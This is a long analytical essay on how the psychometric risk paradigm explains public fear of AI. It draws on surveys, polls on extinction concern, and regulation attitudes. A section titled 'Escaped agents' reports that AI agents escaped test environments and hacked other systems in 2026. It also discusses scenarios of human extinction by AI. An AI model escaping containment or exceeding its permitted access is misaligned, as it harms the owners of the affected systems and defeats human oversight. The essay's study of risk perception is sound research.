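| Overall evaluation | −19.7 | −4.0 |

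The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, even though they thought the developments were more likely to happen. Expertise may not fully explain the difference. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by email, 93 of the 119 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Earlier comparisons of experts and lay people had the same problem.

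Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −.64), as the affect heuristic predicts. This relationship was about half as strong among the experts (−.30). Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that the social risk and social value people see in AI are negatively related.

### One name for many hazards

A person who rates "artificial intelligence" might be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless car or a machine that kills everyone. Suppose people would rate AI-driven job loss (3, 3) for dread and unknown risk, misinformation (3, 4.5) and extinction (7, 6). If a third of respondents have each of these in mind, the average for "AI" is about (4.3, 4.5), which describes none of the three. The Italian workers' average for generative AI is almost exactly the same, but we can't tell from it whether they were thinking of different risks or all had the same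 mildly worrying chatbot in mind.

The workers disagreed more about how risky generative AI is than about any of the other six hazards (a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with .84 for malware), even though they had all read the same definition. Part of the difference from malware is that malware's ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to vary. But ratings of internet browsing had plenty of room to vary, and they still varied less than ratings of AI.

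Risk researchers had already met this problem with railroads, a much older technology. The 1978 questionnaire had a single entry for them, so it could not show whether people judged some kinds of railroad accident differently from others. In his 1987 article, Slovic describes a later study in which Nancy Kraus had people judge 49 railroad accident scenarios that differed in the type of train, the cargo, the location and the cause. Their judgments of these scenarios varied about as much as judgments of the separate hazards on Slovic's map. Accidents with trains carrying hazardous chemicals had the highest signal value.

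AI probably varies at least as much. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) adapted the psychometric paradigm for a survey of 923 Swiss adults in March 2025. Instead of the usual characteristics, participants rated how objective each of 17 tasks was and how risky errors in it would be. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average risk rating ranged from 25 for composing a song to 72 for making a medical diagnosis. That is a wide range for uses of one technology, although participants were rating the risk of errors in the task, not dangers specific to AI.

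Misinformation, job loss and extinction are even further apart. Researchers have asked people how concerned they are about misinformation and job loss. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), for example, includes both in a survey of 12 AI risks. But no published study appears to have asked people to rate any of the three on the nine characteristics, so every entry in this table is an inference about how people would probably answer.

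| Characteristic | Misinformation (inferred) | Job loss (inferred) | Extinction (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people take it on voluntarily? | Mostly not | No | No |
| Is death immediate or delayed? | Few deaths, mostly delayed | Few deaths, mostly delayed | Unclear |
| Do those exposed know the risk? | Partly; they may not spot it | Mostly | No |
| Does science know the risk? | Partly | Partly | No |
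| Can those exposed control it? | Partly, by checking sources | Partly, by retraining | No |
| Is it new? | Old problem, new tools | Old problem, new tools | Yes |
| Does it kill many at once? | No | No | Yes, by definition |
| Do people dread it? | Somewhat | Somewhat | Probably |
| Is it likely to be fatal? | No | No | Yes, by definition |

If these guesses are about right, extinction belongs in the same corner as nuclear reactor accidents, job loss is low on both axes, and misinformation is somewhere between them. But some of the guesses are shaky. Someone who regards extinction by AI as science fiction could think about it calmly and score it low on dread. They might not call it new either, since stories about machines that turn on their makers are older than computers.

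The table also shows how poorly the old questionnaire suits some of AI's harms. Three of the nine scales are about death. The version Hussain and colleagues used, for instance, asks whether "death from this risk" is immediate or delayed, which makes little sense for job loss. A low dread-risk score for job loss might therefore mean only that unemployment rarely kills, even if people take it seriously.

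### Human qualities

Mengchen Dong and colleagues have an explanation for fear of AI that doesn't depend on dread risk or unknown risk. They surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in particular occupations, such as doctor and judge. They asked which human qualities each occupation needs and whether AI could have those qualities, and predicted people's fear from the mismatch between the two. For example, someone who believes a judge has to be fair should fear an AI judge more if they think a machine can never be fair.

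This account differs from Slovic's most clearly for jobs in which mistakes do little harm. Michel and Siegrist asked people how far humans or AI should be involved in different tasks, from 0 for entirely human to 100 for entirely AI. The average was 33 both for composing a song and for making a medical diagnosis. If people objected to AI because of the danger, they should object much less to an AI songwriter than to an AI doctor. Yet slightly more people wanted no AI at all in songwriting (17 percent) than in diagnosis (13 percent).

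People still wanted less AI in tasks where errors seemed risky and more in tasks they considered objective. But across the 17 averages, the correlation between perceived risk and preferred AI involvement is only about −.30. People seem to have at least two reasons for preferring a human: mistakes can be serious, as in diagnosis, and some work, such as a song, is supposed to come from a person.

The Swiss results support Dong and colleagues only indirectly, because preferring a human songwriter is different from fearing an artificial one. Their explanation also applies most naturally to AI that takes over a human role. It could explain why people fear an AI judge, but it is much less clear how it would explain fear of AI-generated misinformation or human extinction.

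## Does dread explain public fear of AI extinction, and is that fear a mistake?

Many Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could wipe out humanity. If dread determined which of AI's dangers people worry about most, extinction should rank first, but it ranks near the bottom in polls. This low ranking doesn't make the fear a mistake. For other hazards, critics of public fear could compare perceived risk with annual deaths, but no such figure exists for AI extinction.

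None of the polls asked people how much they dread extinction by AI, so they can test the psychometric paradigm only indirectly.

### What the polls ask

Between 27 and 73 percent of Americans fear extinction by AI, depending on the poll. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online from 31 March to 2 April. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The oldest of the five is a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

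| Poll | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 45% concerned (18% very) |
| The Argument, in Jain | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant) |
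| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% concerned (38% very) |

Wording probably explains much of this spread. People can easily agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it improbable. The gap between 53 and 27 percent is harder to explain, because both questions are about likelihood. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone, for instance by ending civilisation.

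Questions about concern are also ambiguous. A comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's wording doesn't make clear whether respondents should take probability into account. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance could answer "not very concerned" because it is unlikely, or "very concerned" because it would be so bad.

Pollsters have also found growing unease about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on a survey from 22–28 June that asked how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Concern had grown over the years and was still rising among young adults, as was worry about job loss.

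### Other harms worry people more

Extinction would probably score near the top of the scale on most parts of dread risk, so the paradigm suggests that it should worry people more than AI's other harms do. But in YouGov's April survey, more people were "very concerned" about each of 15 other harms than about extinction. The spread of deepfakes had the highest figure, at 63 percent, followed by a decline in human oversight of decisions (57 percent). The replacement of human jobs was at 45 percent. Even the lowest of the 15, the reinforcement of social biases, was at 37 percent, about twice the figure for extinction.

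A separate YouGov survey about technology in general found the same pattern. In that survey, 41 percent of respondents were concerned that a technology will end the human race, compared with 84 percent who were concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about personal privacy.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi found that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but didn't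 distract them from present harms. Participants still worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

These results are evidence against the idea that dread alone decides what people worry about, but people may still dread extinction. Everyone who filled in the 1978 questionnaire knew that handguns, cars and surgery had already killed people, so none of its nine scales measured whether respondents thought the harm would ever happen. A person could consider extinction from AI the most dreadful outcome imaginable and still not worry about it because they think it is science fiction.

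Some of YouGov's results fit this explanation. Thirty-eight percent of respondents were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about extinction, compared with 7 percent for deepfakes, which people can already see online. Twenty-seven percent thought it unlikely that AI will ever become more intelligent than people. To find out whether disbelief is the reason, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely they think extinction is and how much they dread it.

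People who worry about AI and human survival may be thinking more of human misuse than of machines that act by themselves. When Quinnipiac University pollsters asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

### What people say without a prompt

All of these polls mention AI before asking people about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, instead asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9 percent named AI:

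| Cause | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

Prompted questions measure what people think of a suggested idea rather than what comes to mind unprompted. When YouGov gave people in Britain a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17 percent chose AI, nearly double the unprompted figure. For climate change, the prompted figure was lower, at 38 percent compared with 58 percent unprompted. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be because its respondents nearly always named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two. The higher prompted figure for AI is more striking if YouGov's respondents chose fewer causes overall.

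One possible reason, according to Rethink Priorities, is that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Another is that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In either case, the 9 percent doesn't measure how many people consider extinction by AI possible. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of ending humanity would still leave it out if they thought three other causes were more likely.

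The low unprompted figure suggests that AI extinction isn't on most people's minds, at least in Britain in 2024. Jain's figures suggest the same about American voters two years later. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent expected extinction without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So only around 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters overall.

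### Regulation

The paradigm does better at explaining support for regulation. Slovic found that the more dread risk a hazard has, the more people want it strictly regulated. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues tested a related idea in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Participants rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7. One said that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three said that robots or AIs may harm the participant personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The researchers averaged the four ratings to measure perceived risk.

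People who perceived more risk were much more likely to support slowing AI development (a correlation of .60) and banning advanced AI (.64). Both correlations are high for individuals' answers about a single technology, though close to the one in Slovic's data between the perceived risk of nuclear power and the desire to reduce that risk.

The researchers then held trust, demographics and exposure to AI constant. A person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was .49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and .59 higher in support for bans. No other factor had nearly as large an effect. Support for both policies was higher among people with more trust in government and lower among people with more trust in AI systems.

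Part of the correlation may come from how the questionnaire was worded. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and agreement meant more risk on all four risk statements and more restriction on all three statements about bans. One of the three statements about slowing AI was worded the other way round, which might be why the correlation was slightly lower for slowing AI than for bans.

The study also doesn't show that fear of extinction is what makes people want regulation. Extinction had the lowest average of the four risk items (3.86, just below the midpoint), while harm to future generations had the highest (5.07). In YouGov's April survey, 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 45 percent were concerned about extinction, so at least 30 percent wanted more regulation without that concern.

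Demand for restrictions can also grow while perceived risk stays about the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March with one of 1,320 adults, mostly the same people, from June and July. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. But the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, both changes within the margin of error. People might oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, whatever they think of AI.

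How much restriction people want also depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent preferred a pause and 31 percent preferred continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

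### Escaped agents

Slovic argues that a small accident can alarm people if they take it as a warning of worse to come, a property he calls signal value. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are a natural test of signal value because they harmed computer systems rather than people's lives, but involved a danger that people associate with much larger disasters.

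In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk, a theory of how such an event could have large effects. Most people learn about an accident from others, such as journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each source passes on some details, leaves out others and adds an interpretation, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new laws. Those responses have their own costs, which can spread to other companies and technologies and lead to more news coverage. Three Mile Island is the standard example.

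Regulators' response so far fits the theory. The Next Web wrote in October 2026 that the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. But hacking is itself harmful, and a regulator might investigate it even if nobody saw it as a sign of something worse.

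Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after warnings about rogue agents had been in the news, the figure was 53 percent. But an escaped agent could make people more worried about the future of AI without changing their view of its effect on their daily lives.

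YouGov has asked about extinction in nearly the same words since 2023, which makes for a better comparison. YouGov (2023) found 43 percent concerned that November, and 45 percent were concerned in April 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 percent.

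This is what we would expect if different groups heard different accounts of the same events. President Trump dismissed warnings about extinction, so his supporters may have heard that the danger was exaggerated. But the polls can't separate the effect of the escaped agents from that of warnings by people in the industry. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and the heads of both companies called for slower development. The polls also can't show how much of the liberals' change came before September.

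### The case that dread misleads

Critics can use Slovic's findings about dread to argue that fear of AI is mistaken. Extinction is as dreadful as a hazard can be, but AI has not caused anything like it. On this argument, people are responding to how the danger feels rather than how large it is.

This mistake could result from what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, in which people give little weight to how likely an outcome is when it arouses strong emotion. In one experiment, people would pay only slightly more to avoid a 99 percent chance of a painful electric shock than to avoid a 1 percent chance. When the threat was losing money instead, the amount they would pay depended much more on the odds. If people react to extinction as they did to the shock, a one-in-a-million chance of it could frighten them almost as much as a one-in-ten chance.

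A fear can come from dread and still be justified. Someone terrified of a snake may be reacting to its shape, and the snake may still be venomous. If people would fear extinction by AI however likely it was, their fear is poor evidence of whether the danger is large or small.

The argument also assumes that dread has made the public's fear excessive. Polls provide little evidence of this, since people worry more about deepfakes and privacy than about extinction and rarely make AI a voting issue. Neglect of probability can also make people too calm. People told that the chance of dying on a car trip is one in several million may treat it as zero and not wear a seat belt, though the risk adds up over a lifetime of trips. Some people may dismiss the risk of extinction by AI in the same way.

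### Expected deaths

Showing that the public fears extinction from AI too much would require knowing how large the risk is. The expected number of deaths depends entirely on the probability one assumes.

With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per century means 8 million expected deaths per century, or 80,000 a year. A 1 percent chance per decade means 80 million expected deaths per decade, or 8 million a year. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent and the median about 15 percent. Spread over 75 years, these fall in between or somewhat above:

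| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% per century | 80,000 |
| 1% by 2100 | about 1.1 million |
| 1% per decade | 8 million |
| 15% by 2100 | 16 million |
| 10% per decade | 80 million |

For comparison, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. On the first row, AI extinction is a much smaller risk than cars, and someone who fears it more would be making the mistake that critics describe. On the last row, it would cause more expected deaths than all current causes of death combined, and almost everyone would be worrying too little. (These are averages over what might happen. In any actual year, extinction kills either nobody or everybody.)

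Death statistics cannot settle which row is right. Nobody could have a record of past human extinctions, and AI systems powerful enough to cause one may not exist yet, so the lack of deaths so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. People have to estimate the risk from arguments about how AI will develop and whether humans can control it. So neither people who think the fear is excessive nor people who think it is too weak can rely on the old comparison between public fear and expected fatalities.

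### Experts and stories

Some people who know the technology well share the fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate is hard to dismiss as a lay person's ignorance, and it falls on or beyond the last row of the table.

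It is still one person's judgment, though, and he, like the public, has no accident record to check it against. People who consider AI dangerous are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so the views of people in that field may not represent those of experts in general. The academic experts in Brauner's German study saw less risk in AI than the public did, although they weren't estimating the chance of extinction. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

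Stories plausibly inflate the fear too. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity, dates from 1920, before electronic computers existed. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* have since made murderous machines easy to imagine, which may make them seem more likely. In the Zurich experiments, catastrophic headlines alone made people more afraid of catastrophe.

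However, only 9 percent of British adults thought of AI when asked about extinction, which suggests that films don't strongly affect what people expect. A century of robot stories may instead have made the idea familiar but hard to take seriously. The split between liberals and conservatives is better evidence that something besides the facts affects people's fear, since both groups had the same news available. It doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.
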